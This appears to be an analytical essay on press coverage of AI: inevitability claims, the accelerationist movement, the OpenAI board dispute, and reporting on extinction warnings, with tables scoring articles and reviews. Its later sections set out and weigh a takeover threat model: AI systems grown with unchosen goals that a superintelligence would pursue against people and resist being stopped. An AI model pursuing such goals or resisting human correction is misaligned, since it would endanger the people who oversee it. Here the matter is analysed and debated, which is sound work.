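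MIRI agrees with accelerationists that no single company can stop AI, since it thinks a company that stops alone achieves nothing. Accelerationists conclude that their own side should race, while MIRI concludes that governments need a treaty. A journalist who writes that nobody can stop AI goes beyond what both camps believe, leaving out the treaty and taking a side, probably without meaning to.

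The other two positions are compatible with the view that AI is inevitable. Gebru and colleagues want rules for companies, and rules could shape how AI develops even if its arrival is inevitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and want society to become more resilient. The coverage that Magalhães and Smit describe therefore works against people who want to halt or refuse AI, but leaves plenty of room for regulation, including rules that would cost the companies a lot of money. "Serving the interests of Big Tech" therefore seems too strong a description of this coverage.

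According to The Nation (2026), New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger attacked Google, Meta and OpenAI by name in a 2026 speech to other news executives. This is also some evidence against the charge, but it doesn't settle much, because publishers have a commercial interest in their fight with AI companies, and a newspaper can be hostile to those companies while its reporters write as though nobody can stop them.

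The claim that AI is inevitable is also more accurate for some readers than for others. The Brazilian government can't stop an American company from training a model, but it can restrict how Brazilian schools and hospitals use it. Paganoni and Becerra cite a study of the Argentine press by Sandoval, which suggests that coverage presents innovation as something developed countries decide, and so may weaken demands for regulation at home. "AI is coming" is a fair description of what Argentine readers can expect from Californian companies, but it is misleading if they take it to mean that Argentina has no decisions to make.

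### Can journalists report it as a forecast?

Articles can forecast AI's future without claiming that people have no choice about it. "Most hospitals will use AI by 2035" is a forecast, while "Hospitals have no choice" is a claim about what hospitals are able to do. Somebody can be 95% sure that nobody will stop AI and still believe that governments could. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI who spoke to the Carnegie Council, rejects inevitability, arguing that AI reflects deliberate human decisions. It does, but those decisions can be very predictable.

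A fair report would name the forecaster, give the conditions, and say who could change the outcome. It should also be careful because such forecasts can help make themselves true. If enough officials read that a ban is hopeless, nobody will propose one. But that isn't a good reason to play down a well-founded forecast, because a reporter who did so to keep resistance alive would be campaigning.

Events since September 2023 have mostly supported the forecast. Noam Chomsky and co-authors wrote in the New York Times that year that distinctively human faculties "cannot" emerge while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field, and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. Journalists who expected AI to matter a great deal, without claiming to know how, look sensible now. Still, three years of rapid progress show only that nobody stopped AI, and don't prove that stopping it was impossible.

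The press did give some objectors a voice. The Guardian printed *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), and Paganoni and Becerra found that reports on labour conflicts, such as the 2023 Hollywood strike, amplified the views of workers and unions. But most of these objectors wanted to limit AI, not abolish it, and a few opinion pieces can't show what ordinary coverage is like. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) covers 3,560 articles from July 2023 to February 2024, enough for someone to count how often Brazilian coverage mentions refusing AI as an option.

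### A "cold controversy" in Canada

In 2023, Guillaume Dandurand, Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge argued that Canadian newspapers had kept AI a "cold" controversy. Scholars of science call a controversy hot while people openly argue about the facts and who should have a say, and cold when the matter looks settled. In their account, journalists presumed a consensus, so dissent didn't reach print.

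A year later, McKelvey and Roberge restated the argument with two other researchers in *(Un)Stable Diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024). They say new AI technologies "almost always arrive as good news" in journalists' accounts because AI is hard to explain to the public and because newsrooms are merging and increasingly writing for business readers.

This complaint differs from that of Magalhães and Smit, who describe plenty of argument about AI in the newspapers they studied. The dates may explain part of the difference, since work published in 2023 could cover little of the argument that followed the pause letter. After that letter, AI was plainly no longer a cold controversy, and Hinton, a Canadian professor, was among those who intensified the debate.

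McKelvey and colleagues say that the pause letter shaped months of coverage, and they class much of the alarm as "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that takes a company's inflated claims about its product at face value. They also credit "the narrative of fear" with a rise in share prices. Their evidence for that is thin, because the bank they quote, Morgan Stanley, was telling investors about a $6 trillion opportunity, which sounds much more like hope than fear.

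The theory is also hard to test. If praise, silence and alarm all help AI companies, almost any coverage confirms it, and nobody can use it to tell whether coverage has improved. McKelvey and colleagues make an exception for criticism that informs and empowers the public, but to make the theory testable, they would have to say how to recognise such criticism before knowing whom it helps.

### Extinction risk in five British articles

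Horváthová's thesis is minor evidence, but it is one of the few close readings that deal specifically with extinction. Horváthová searched a database for articles from the six months between ChatGPT's release and 30 May 2023, found 196 relevant ones among 423 results, and chose five for close reading. Horváthová declares left-wing politics and opposition to talk of distant AI dangers, and says that an impression of the press's "focus on distant apocalyptic futures" prompted the research. This disclosure is useful to readers, but a researcher who starts with that impression and selects five articles out of 196 is quite likely to confirm it.

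Most of the 196 articles mentioned extinction only in passing. Even in the five read closely, the writers typically quoted a famous person's warning and then moved on to jobs, China or regulation, saying little about how extinction might happen. Their readers would have learned that Hinton or Musk was worried, but hardly any of MIRI's reasons for worrying. Five articles are too few to show that this was typical, but anyone could check the other 191 against the argument checklist.

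Other conclusions are shakier. Horváthová finds technological determinism in a Daily Mail article that makes AI sound like an independent power. But Horváthová also reports that the article's author ended by suggesting that people abandon AI development altogether, which someone who thought AI was unstoppable wouldn't recommend.

The thesis also criticises the five articles for not mentioning effective altruism, although they feature several people and organisations involved in it. The criticism may be fair, but the thesis gets some of these connections wrong. It says Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Life Institute, but the founders were Max Tegmark and several others. It also calls Altman a prominent effective altruist, though he has publicly criticised the movement.

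Later events have also weakened the charge that these articles blur fact and fiction. Horváthová relies on a 2018 book by Meredith Broussard that calls general AI "the stuff of dreams", and criticises journalists for writing more about what AI might do than about what it could already do. A reporter who speculated in early 2023 that AI might produce a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem would have been right, but would still have fitted the thesis's description of myth-making.

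## How the press has portrayed accelerationists

Nobody seems to have counted how often the press reports the case for acceleration, so the evidence has to come from case reports, which describe how particular outlets covered a particular event. A case report can show that a claim was published, who made it, and whether it matches the document or event it describes, but not how common such coverage was. The articles people remember are often the ones they argued about, and a long hostile profile is easier to remember than the short news stories that most people read.

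### Reading articles against the checklist

An article gets one of four marks for each of the five accelerationist arguments on the checklist. The table below has a column for each argument.

- "Stated" means that readers get the claim and at least some of the reason for it, from the writer or in a quotation.
- "Answered" means that somebody in the article also replies to it.
- "In passing" covers slogans and bare mentions, such as a description of a party banner reading "Accelerate or die".
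- A dash means that the argument doesn't appear.

An article that answers an argument may be hostile, but its readers have at least met the argument.

The table covers six complete articles published between October 2023 and early 2024. Incomplete articles were not marked because an argument missing from the opening may appear near the end. The six are mostly columns and long features, and no second coder checked the marks, so the table is an interpretation of these texts rather than a measurement of the press. Anyone with the articles and the checklist can dispute a mark.

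### Responses to the manifesto

Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023, and Fortune ran two responses the next morning, less than two hours apart. In the first, Roberts (2023) found the manifesto "less notable for its substance than for its style" and called Andreessen an expert "media manipulator". In the second, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) took the substance seriously and argued with it.

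Meyer quotes the claim that people will die if AI is slowed, then asks whether anyone seriously wants to slow it in science and medicine, and points to the lives that AI could end. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the pause proposed in the March letter would also have delayed any use doctors might have made of more powerful general-purpose systems. The second reply summarizes the argument of those who fear that AI could cause human extinction, but Meyer doesn't develop it.

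Meyer also concedes that some people see nothing good in AI. According to Meyer, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, believes generative AI has no positive use. Meyer's main complaint is that Andreessen attacks everyone whose views fall between Whittaker's and his own, including people who want the abundance he describes and would like some risk management along the way.

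404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* is more hostile. The headline stretches the original slightly, since Andreessen wrote about "any deceleration of AI", though that clearly includes regulation. The article never addresses his claim that delay kills people, but it does dispute his use of the Luddites. Andreessen writes that progress has continued for centuries despite "howling from Communists and Luddites", and 404 Media asked Brian Merchant, who has written a book about the Luddites, to reply. Merchant says they were protesting against the use of machines to force them into factories and push down their wages, not against technology itself. If he is right, the Luddites are a poor example of a mistaken panic.

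Critics and admirers of Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" agree that the press disliked it. Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" Is Just Old-School Reactionary Elitism* (2024) describes the response of the technology and business press as "almost all of it negative", and approves of much of that criticism. On the admirers' side, The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* lists insults including the writer Kara Swisher's "boneheaded" and a TechCrunch headline asking when Andreessen had last talked to a poor person. VentureBeat built its report around his list of enemies, which it said had "shocked Silicon Valley". Some readers were kinder, including the statistician Nate Silver, who agreed with 84% of the manifesto's 108 or so statements, though not with Andreessen's accelerationism where extinction risk is concerned.

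Hostility came from the right as well as the left. A writer in the conservative magazine The American Mind accused Andreessen of arguing against an imaginary opponent, much as 404 Media had. The writer also complained that Andreessen never says what he means by "technology", but he defines it near the start as "new knowledge, new tools, what the Greeks called techne".

The manifesto is also a poor guide to the accelerationist case, which limits what readers could learn from articles about it. In his June essay, Andreessen told the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers and complained that nobody can test the extinction claim. The October manifesto reduces the story to the words "regulatory capture" in a list of enemies and omits the complaint. It mentions "existential risk" only as one of the names of a "demoralization campaign". A reporter who read nothing else by Andreessen would have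 found little to report about either argument.

### The fight at OpenAI

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back by the following Tuesday. The board gave the public almost no explanation, and accelerationists supplied their own within hours of the dismissal. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, an early 2024 feature by Dodds in the Independent, reports that one young entrepreneur called the dismissal a "doomer terrorist opening salvo" and that Andreessen posted "E/Acc!"

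Some outlets adopted this account. Julia Steinberg, in The Free Press, described an ideological contest between effective altruists and e/acc, and concluded that "the e/accs are in control". She had some grounds for this, since two of the directors who removed Altman supported effective altruism and Altman had once posted "you cannot outaccelerate me". But she relied on a single unnamed source for the claim that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to resign shared the e/acc mindset. They may have had other reasons for wanting Altman back, such as the value of their shares. Prospect was more careful, writing that the drama "appeared" to be a debate between doomers and accelerationists.

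The account soon looked much weaker, because a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little role. The directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power within the company and escaping their oversight, and staff had accused him of dishonesty. Altman denied trying to manipulate the board but admitted that he had sometimes been "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it.

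In March 2024, OpenAI announced that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal and attributed it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said he had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI commissioned the review and Toner was defending her own vote, but both indicate that the directors had stopped trusting Altman. Safety was involved because a board can't supervise it without accurate information, rather than because of a dispute over how fast to build AI.

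The error mattered more than most because general readers often first encountered accelerationists as the winners of the OpenAI dispute, which had little to do with them. Citation Needed dates the entry of the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream to that dispute. Even after Altman's return, Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* found "very little in the popular media" about accelerationists.

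### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023, Forbes identified the person behind the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer who had founded Extropic, an AI hardware company. Forbes said naming him was in the public interest because his influence was growing. Objectors, including the technology site Pirate Wires, accused Forbes of doxxing, which means publishing a person's identity or private details without consent. Verdon discusses the experience in a podcast episode listed on Mofibo.

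TFTC reports that Verdon defended anonymity in a later interview, calling pseudonyms "very crucial" to an efficient marketplace of ideas. Nadia Asparouhova gives a more practical reason in The New Atlantis, writing that Verdon and his friends worked for large technology companies when they began posting and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work.

By December 2023, Verdon had left Google and was running his own company, so the practical reason for his anonymity had mostly lapsed. The best argument for naming him is that he was urging the world to build AI without restraint while running a company that built AI hardware, and his followers had no way of knowing that. The Free Press reports that he announced $14.1 million in funding after the article appeared, and that one of his investors was Garry Tan, another prominent e/acc supporter and the president of Y Combinator, a firm that backs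 start-ups. If Forbes had reported Verdon's financial stake but withheld his name, nobody could have checked the story.

His name doesn't affect whether his arguments are good. All four profiles in the table below retell the unmasking, but only The Free Press reports how much money his company had raised.

### The profiles

Malcolm Collins, a leader of the movement to raise birth rates, told Dodds that he had hoped to make allies among the accelerationists but found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Their absence probably explains much of the coverage, because reporters describing the movement in late 2023 had to rely on tweets, a merchandise shop, a few investors with "e/acc" beside their names, and a San Francisco club night with music by the pop star Grimes.

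Kevin Roose introduced e/acc to readers of the New York Times that December. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI*, Roose defined it as the belief that AI should move as fast as possible "with no guardrails or gatekeepers standing in the way". This fairly describes the movement's view of regulation, but readers could easily take "guardrails" to include engineers' own work to make AI safe, which the founders say they support. Asparouhova quotes bayeslord, Verdon's pseudonymous co-founder, calling such work "valuable" and asking people to stop posting that e/acc is against it. None of the other five articles in the table mentions this.

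The most hostile profile is Breland's *Merchants of Death* (2024), which Mother Jones published in an issue on American oligarchy. Breland rejects the claim that growth is good because nature tends towards it, arguing that what is natural needn't be right. He also disputes the claim that new minds would build a better world. People already know how to reduce homelessness and maternal deaths, he argues, and lawmakers who won't pay for those measures now won't do so because a machine tells them to. This second argument is strong on homelessness but much weaker on diseases that nobody can yet cure.

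These replies fill two of about twenty paragraphs. Nick Land appears in seven. He is a British philosopher whose early work welcomed capitalism's acceleration towards destruction and who later moved to the far right. Breland has reason to mention Land, since Andreessen borrows his phrase "techno-capital machine" and lists him among his "patron saints". But the list has 56 names, including Ada Lovelace and Bertrand Russell. Breland also writes that accelerationists are "not committed to, well, people" in the long run. That is a reasonable reading of Verdon, but Breland doesn't mention that Andreessen's manifesto calls for a world population of 50 billion or more.

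Unlike Breland's hostile essay, Asparouhova's is sympathetic. She thinks that Silicon Valley lost confidence after the public turned on it in 2016, and that e/acc gave engineers permission to be proud of their work again. She disputes that the movement is far-right, citing a Twitter poll in which its followers split about evenly between left and right. Neither writer has strong evidence about the movement's politics. Breland relies on the opinions of a philosopher whose readers may not share them, and Asparouhova's poll was informal, so we don't know who answered it.

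Despite their apparent differences, both essays explain accelerationism by how it makes people feel. Breland describes it as a way of feeling good about getting rich, and Asparouhova describes it as a recovery from shame. Asparouhova also suggests that fear of AI appeals to people who find comfort in "predicting human behavior with math". Even if these explanations are true, they don't make it any more or less likely that slowing AI would be a mistake.

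Dodds covers the widest range of positions. Besides accelerationists and people who fear extinction, the feature includes the philosopher Émile Torres, who calls the quarrel "a family dispute" that leaves out algorithmic bias, discrimination and environmental damage. The New Yorker's Andrew Marantz reported on both subcultures in March 2024, but spent most of his time with the people who fear AI.

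| Article | Delay forgoes cures and growth | Past fears exaggerated | Regulation entrenches large firms | Rival would take the lead | Extinction claim untestable | Space for parties, slogans and personalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's manifesto, for comparison | Stated | Stated | In passing | Stated | — | Written largely in slogans |
| Meyer, Fortune | Answered | — | — | — | — | Little |
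| 404 Media | Stated | Answered | — | — | — | Little |
| Breland, Mother Jones | Answered, on growth only | — | — | — | — | Most |
| Steinberg, The Free Press | In passing | — | Stated | — | — | Most |
| Asparouhova, The New Atlantis | Stated | — | In passing | — | — | Little on parties, much on the industry's mood |
| Dodds, the Independent | Stated | — | — | — | — | Some |

All six articles include the argument about delay in some form, but two of the five accelerationist arguments appear in none of them. The first is that a rival country would take the lead, even though Andreessen argues in the manifesto that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". The second is that nobody can test the extinction claim, which is the accelerationists' most direct reply to the people they call doomers.

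Articles sympathetic to the movement were no more complete than others. The Free Press's article gives the fullest version of the argument about large firms, through the technology founder Antonio García Martínez, who says that the biggest companies use AI safety as an excuse to keep start-ups from competing. But it includes no reply to him, and it devotes far more space to a 23-year-old founder who was upset when he turned nineteen that he had not lived up to the emperor Augustus. The Free Press had also published Andreessen's June essay and an opposing one by Paul Kingsnorth, so its regular readers could have found the missing arguments in those.

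### Accelerationists' complaints about the press

Accelerationists complain that the press is relentlessly gloomy about technology. Andreessen opens "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" with "We are being lied to" and says that people are told to be "angry, bitter, and resentful" about technology. The Center for Growth and Opportunity describes a "constant media barrage" about its dangers. Meyer replied, "Are we?", and Fast and Horvitz's finding that optimism about AI long prevailed in the New York Times partly supports his doubt. But warnings about AI multiplied after ChatGPT's release, so the complaint had become more reasonable by the time Andreessen made it.

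The second complaint is that journalists mock the case for acceleration without understanding it. *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, published in Faster, Please!, makes this charge in its title. The table lends the complaint some support, as do The American Mind's mistake about the definition of technology and the fact that coverage rarely mentions the founders' support for safety work. But accelerationists also made themselves hard to take seriously. Verdon admitted that his first announcement was partly a joke and appeared at a panel as a bare-chested cartoon. Grimes warned the founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and might bring on the regulation they feared.

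Andreessen wasn't always willing to hear replies, either. He had already blocked 404 Media's reporter on Twitter when the manifesto appeared. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed him at length that February, published a reply that took the manifesto's arguments one by one, which accelerationists say journalists won't do. The New Yorker reports that Andreessen then blocked Patel too.

### From subculture to Washington

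At the end of 2023, accelerationists were losing in Washington. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, and The Free Press reported that his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had rejected "effective acceleration" by name, calling it "too dangerous." Just over a year later, Donald Trump was president again, with Andreessen's support. Trump cancelled Biden's order and made David Sacks, another venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

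The dispute then moved to state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to block such laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who prefer one national policy to separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

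These stories cover business lobbying and government policy, and a reporter can write them without using the word "accelerationism". They also suit political reporters much better than e/acc did, because a political committee has to disclose its donors and a law has a text, while Collins couldn't find even an e/acc conference. The change helps readers see who is paying and what they want. But a story about donations can leave out the arguments, just as a story about a party can. A reader might learn how much a committee spent against Bores without learning why its donors think a state safety law would do harm, or why Bores thinks it wouldn't.

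The older style persists. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* introduces Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. A few lines later, it quotes a guest on Tucker Carlson's show as saying that Land talks about being in communication with Satan.

By contrast, The New York Review of Books had moved on to policy by November 2024. Sue Halpern, reviewing a book by Verity Harding, formerly head of public policy at Google DeepMind, takes up the rival-country argument that is missing from all six articles in the table. Halpern calls the idea of AI as a "geopolitical battlefield" a "convenient pretext" for developing it without restraint. That may describe the motives of some people who use the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. To answer it, a writer would have to say whether China would overtake a slower United States,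 or explain, as MIRI does, why winning the race wouldn't help.

Reporting on Sacks has concentrated on his financial interests. In November 2025, the New York Times reported that he had kept hundreds of investments in technology companies that could benefit from policies he was helping to shape. Sacks denied any conflict of interest and published a letter in which his lawyers accused the newspaper of setting out to find one. Readers can check this dispute against ethics filings and lists of shareholdings, but they had no comparable records for most claims about what e/acc believed. The filings don't show, however, whether Sacks is right that state laws would slow American companies and help China.

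## How the press reported extinction warnings from 2023 to 2025

Five events between March and June 2023 brought extinction risk to general readers: the pause letter, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time magazine, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the one-sentence extinction statement and a Time cover. Two longer works set off a second round of coverage in 2025: the *AI 2027* scenario and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Reporters had less excuse for leaving out the argument in 2025, when they had hundreds of pages of it, than in 2023, when they had mostly short documents signed by famous people.

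### The pause letter and the essay in Time

The pause letter contains two of the checklist's four extinction-risk arguments, both in one sentence about laboratories racing to build "digital minds" that even their creators can't understand or reliably control. It also raises the question of whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, but gives no reason why such minds would, so reporters who wanted one had to ask someone.

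The names were easier to report than the arguments. Business Insider named two of the letter's 1,125 signatories, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and introduced Yudkowsky as a researcher who had warned about AI for more than twenty years. Readers could learn from this that well-known people were worried, which was news, but not why they were worried.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay Time published on 29 March, Yudkowsky argued that people learn from failure with other technologies and try again, but nobody would survive a failed attempt at superintelligence. He added that engineers rarely get anything hard right on the first critical try. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced by air strikes on data centres that broke it. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

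*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an opinion piece in Time by one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, presented both the reasons for expecting extinction and the case for bombing data centres. One reader, commenting under a copy on an effective altruism forum, took the piece as a call for pre-emptive strikes even against nuclear powers. Another pointed out that it had reached a White House press briefing, where a Fox News reporter read out its prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

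### Hinton's interview and the extinction statement

Cade Metz's interview with Hinton in the New York Times of 1 May 2023 explained more than most short news stories do. Hinton's immediate worries were job losses and false images and text. He also worried about humanity, because AI systems pick up unexpected behaviour from the data they learn from and companies were starting to let them run the code they write. He expected the race between Google and Microsoft to become global unless governments regulated it, and he wanted researchers to hold off building much larger systems until they knew whether they could control them.

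That covers three of the four arguments, at least in outline. It leaves out the argument that a capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction, so a reader could reasonably wonder why people wouldn't switch it off. Metz also reported that many experts, including some of Hinton's own students and colleagues, thought the threat hypothetical, but he didn't give their reasons. Hinton disputed the article's implication that he had left Google to criticise the company, saying he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

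The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 gave no reasons for its warning. Chris Vallance's report for the BBC took four from the website of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organised the statement: chemical weapons designed with AI, misinformation that undermines collective decisions, rulers who use AI for surveillance and censorship, and people growing dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. These are real concerns, but it is hard to see how misinformation would kill everyone, and the list leaves out the argument about a machine with goals of its own.

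Vallance explained the dissenters' view more clearly. He quoted Narayanan, who said that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause such disasters and that talk of them distracted people from more immediate harms. BBC readers therefore got a clear reason to doubt that AI would escape human control, but no clear reason to fear that it would. Horváthová's five British articles had a similar gap.

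Time's cover for 12 June 2023 carried the words "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word, and a question about how real the risk was. People who saw only the cover read the question but none of the evidence.

Reporting that relies on signatories' fame invites attacks on their motives. Religion News Service quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who accept that some signatories are sincere but suspect others of using danger as "a splashy way to hype their power". They name Musk and Sam Altman, who have AI companies to fund, and MIRI's Malo Bourgon, who has a research centre to fund. The suspicion is reasonable for the executives but less so for Bourgon, because his organisation wants governments to ban the work that attracts investors. An executive can also exaggerate a danger that turns out to be real, so readers still need to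 see the argument that the danger exists.

### "AI 2027"

The *AI 2027* scenario gave reporters an account of how AI progress could speed up. In it, AI systems become better programmers than people and then take over the work of improving AI. Kevin Roose explained this in the New York Times in April 2025 and quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who doubted that the forecast rested on scientific evidence or on how AI was developing.

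That August the Atlantic published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), whose standfirst called the industry's apocalyptic voices more panicked and "harder to dismiss". Wong gave two reasons. The first, which he introduced with the words "substance aside", was that the warnings had become more persuasive. He thought that short statements and open letters were easier to dismiss than a long report with data, appendices and "rambling footnotes", and he mentioned that Vice President J. D. Vance had read *AI 2027*. The second reason was that there was more evidence than before, and it was more worrying.

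A detailed forecast deserves attention more because readers can test it than because of its footnotes. Unlike a one-sentence statement about global priorities, it contains predictions that readers can check, such as whether AI is doing most of the programming at AI companies by a certain month. This partly answers Andreessen's complaint that nobody can test the extinction claim. The New Yorker's Joshua Rothman made good use of this in May 2025 by comparing the scenario with Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which let readers see that the two sides disagree about how quickly AI will change the world.

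### The book's argument in three steps

Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument goes roughly like this.

1. Companies don't write an AI system's goals into it. They grow the system through training, and it ends up with aims that nobody chose.
2. A superintelligence with such aims would kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms and their planet for something else and because they might get in its way.
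3. People couldn't stop it once it existed, and they would get no second try. So nobody should build it.

The exact wording matters because a critic can refute a careless version without refuting the argument itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, described the second step as the claim that any AI smarter than people "will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans", and objected that existing systems have shown no malice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that the book's argument requires only that AI be indifferent to people. An AI could kill people without malice, just as people destroy many things they have nothing against.

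Marcus also complained that the book's story of an AI takeover depends on a string of unlikely events. A story with five steps, each with an even chance of happening, has about a 3% chance overall. Mowshowitz answered that a superintelligence would have other plans ready when one failed. If it had twenty independent plans, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Real plans wouldn't be independent, since a defence against one might work against several, but the low probability of one story is still only weak evidence that the overall risk is low.

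But Marcus agreed with much of the book. He thinks that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want, that superintelligence might come fairly soon, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He disagrees with the book mainly about how certain the disaster is.

### Which steps the reviewers reported

Reviewers in five general-interest outlets passed on very different amounts of this. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, wrote for the New Statesman, a left-wing British weekly, and Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, for its conservative rival, The Spectator. McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, wrote for the New Zealand Listener, and Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, for Reason, an American libertarian magazine. The Washington Post's review also reached readers in Nevada, through an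 excerpt in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*

The table uses the same marks as the table of articles on accelerationists, so "answered" means that the reviewer reports an argument and disputes it. The last two arguments come from the checklist. The dashes in the Review-Journal's row apply only to the excerpt.

| Review | 1. Goals nobody chose | 2. It would kill people | 3. Nobody could stop it | Companies can't stop alone | Ban or treaty | Space for authors, style and community |
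|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins | In passing | In passing | — | — | — | Nearly all |
| Ball | Stated | Answered | Answered | — | Answered | About half |
| McLauchlan | Answered | Answered | Stated | In passing | Answered | Some |
| Chilson | Answered | Answered | Answered | — | Answered | Little |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal | Stated | Stated | — | — | — | About half |

Four of the five explain the first step, the one general readers are least likely to know. McLauchlan gives the fullest account in the least space. He says programmers can't rewrite an AI system the way they can rewrite ordinary software, and that people can retrain or switch off today's systems only because people are still smarter. He then lists objections, including that the technology might plateau and that if superintelligence usually got out of control, alien machines would already have covered up the stars.

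Ball's main complaint is that the book never explains why safeguards would fail or why AI would necessarily kill everyone. McLauchlan found an answer in the same book. Ball may think that answer is poor, but Spectator readers can't judge it because he spends the space on the parables that open the chapters, which he says have the depth of a school play about road safety. They involve a tiger god, birds that keep stones in their nests, and Aztecs who have never heard of guns.

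None of the five explains why a company can't solve the problem by stopping on its own. McLauchlan comes closest when he says that nobody will write off so much shareholder value. Metz had covered the race between companies in his 2023 interview. Without that explanation, readers can't see why the authors want governments to act together rather than just asking OpenAI to be careful, and the authors seem to propose a ban because they like drastic measures.

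The reviewers also disagree about what the ban involves. Watkins says the authors have toned themselves down for the mass market, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". But Chilson quotes the book's call for "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" against rogue data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. The Time essay didn't propose nuclear strikes either, so the proposal has hardly changed. McLauchlan attributes the call for air strikes to a recent New York Times op-ed, apparently meaning the Time essay, which was more than two years old.

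Ball's criticism of this proposal is the strongest part of his review. He doubts that nuclear powers would trust one another to keep their promises, or that China would do nothing while America bombed North Korea over AI research. The authors think the risk is worth taking because, in a line Chilson quotes, "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". That argument is persuasive only to someone who already accepts the three steps.

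### Chilson's review in detail

Chilson's review deserves a closer look because, although hostile, it spends most of its length on the argument.

Chilson first objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence, which is as predicting the world and steering it. He says this assumes what they need to prove, since anything intelligent then counts as something that acts on the world. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online material that good prediction sometimes needs action, as when a scientist runs an experiment. Chilson answers that a weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts but still couldn't control the weather.

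He seems right that prediction needn't turn into action by itself, but the danger doesn't depend on that. Companies are deliberately building systems that act, because customers will pay for software that books a flight as well as finding it.

Chilson answers this too, saying that language models only predict the next item in a sequence, and that engineers build the parts of an AI agent that set goals, plan and act by traditional methods that people can understand. If that were true, much of the first step would fail, but it was already a poor description of AI agents when he wrote it. In a typical coding agent, the hand-written software passes messages back and forth and runs commands, while the trained model, which nobody can read, does the planning and decides what to do next.

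His third objection is that people live safely with many things they neither designed nor fully understand, such as markets, farming and social customs. A superintelligence would also have to deal with those systems, and even the cleverest predictor has no shortcut for predicting some of them, which is a good reason to doubt that it could control everything. But markets consist of people, who have an interest in staying alive, and an AI system could be dangerous without foreseeing everything, just as people have wiped out many species without being able to predict ecosystems.

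Chilson describes the proposed remedy as a ban on all AI research, policed by international forces, that would put the world on a permanent war footing. McLauchlan describes it more narrowly, as a halt to advanced research and large training runs until somebody solves the problem of AI's goals. Chilson counts the health and productivity benefits that AI already delivers among the things the ban would take away, but people could keep many of those under McLauchlan's version.

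Chilson's remarks about Yudkowsky take up two of the review's 23 paragraphs, and the review would be complete without them. He says that Yudkowsky dropped out of high school, may have sped up the AI development he now condemns, and influences wealthy donors through the rationalist movement. He adds that such rhetoric could encourage terrorism, but notes that the authors warn readers against violence.

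### Reviewing the authors

Watkins's review is mostly about Yudkowsky himself. It covers his schooling, his message boards, his very long Harry Potter fan fiction, the donors and celebrities who admire him, and his brother's death in 2004. Watkins concludes that Yudkowsky was never really writing about AI, only "about and against death". Watkins says he can't tell readers whether AI will kill everyone.

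Fear of death is not quite convincing even as a psychological explanation for the demand for a ban. Watkins reports that Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who hoped superintelligence would let people live forever. Fear of death would explain that hope at least as well, so it can't explain why he changed his mind. His stated reasons might, but Watkins leaves them out.

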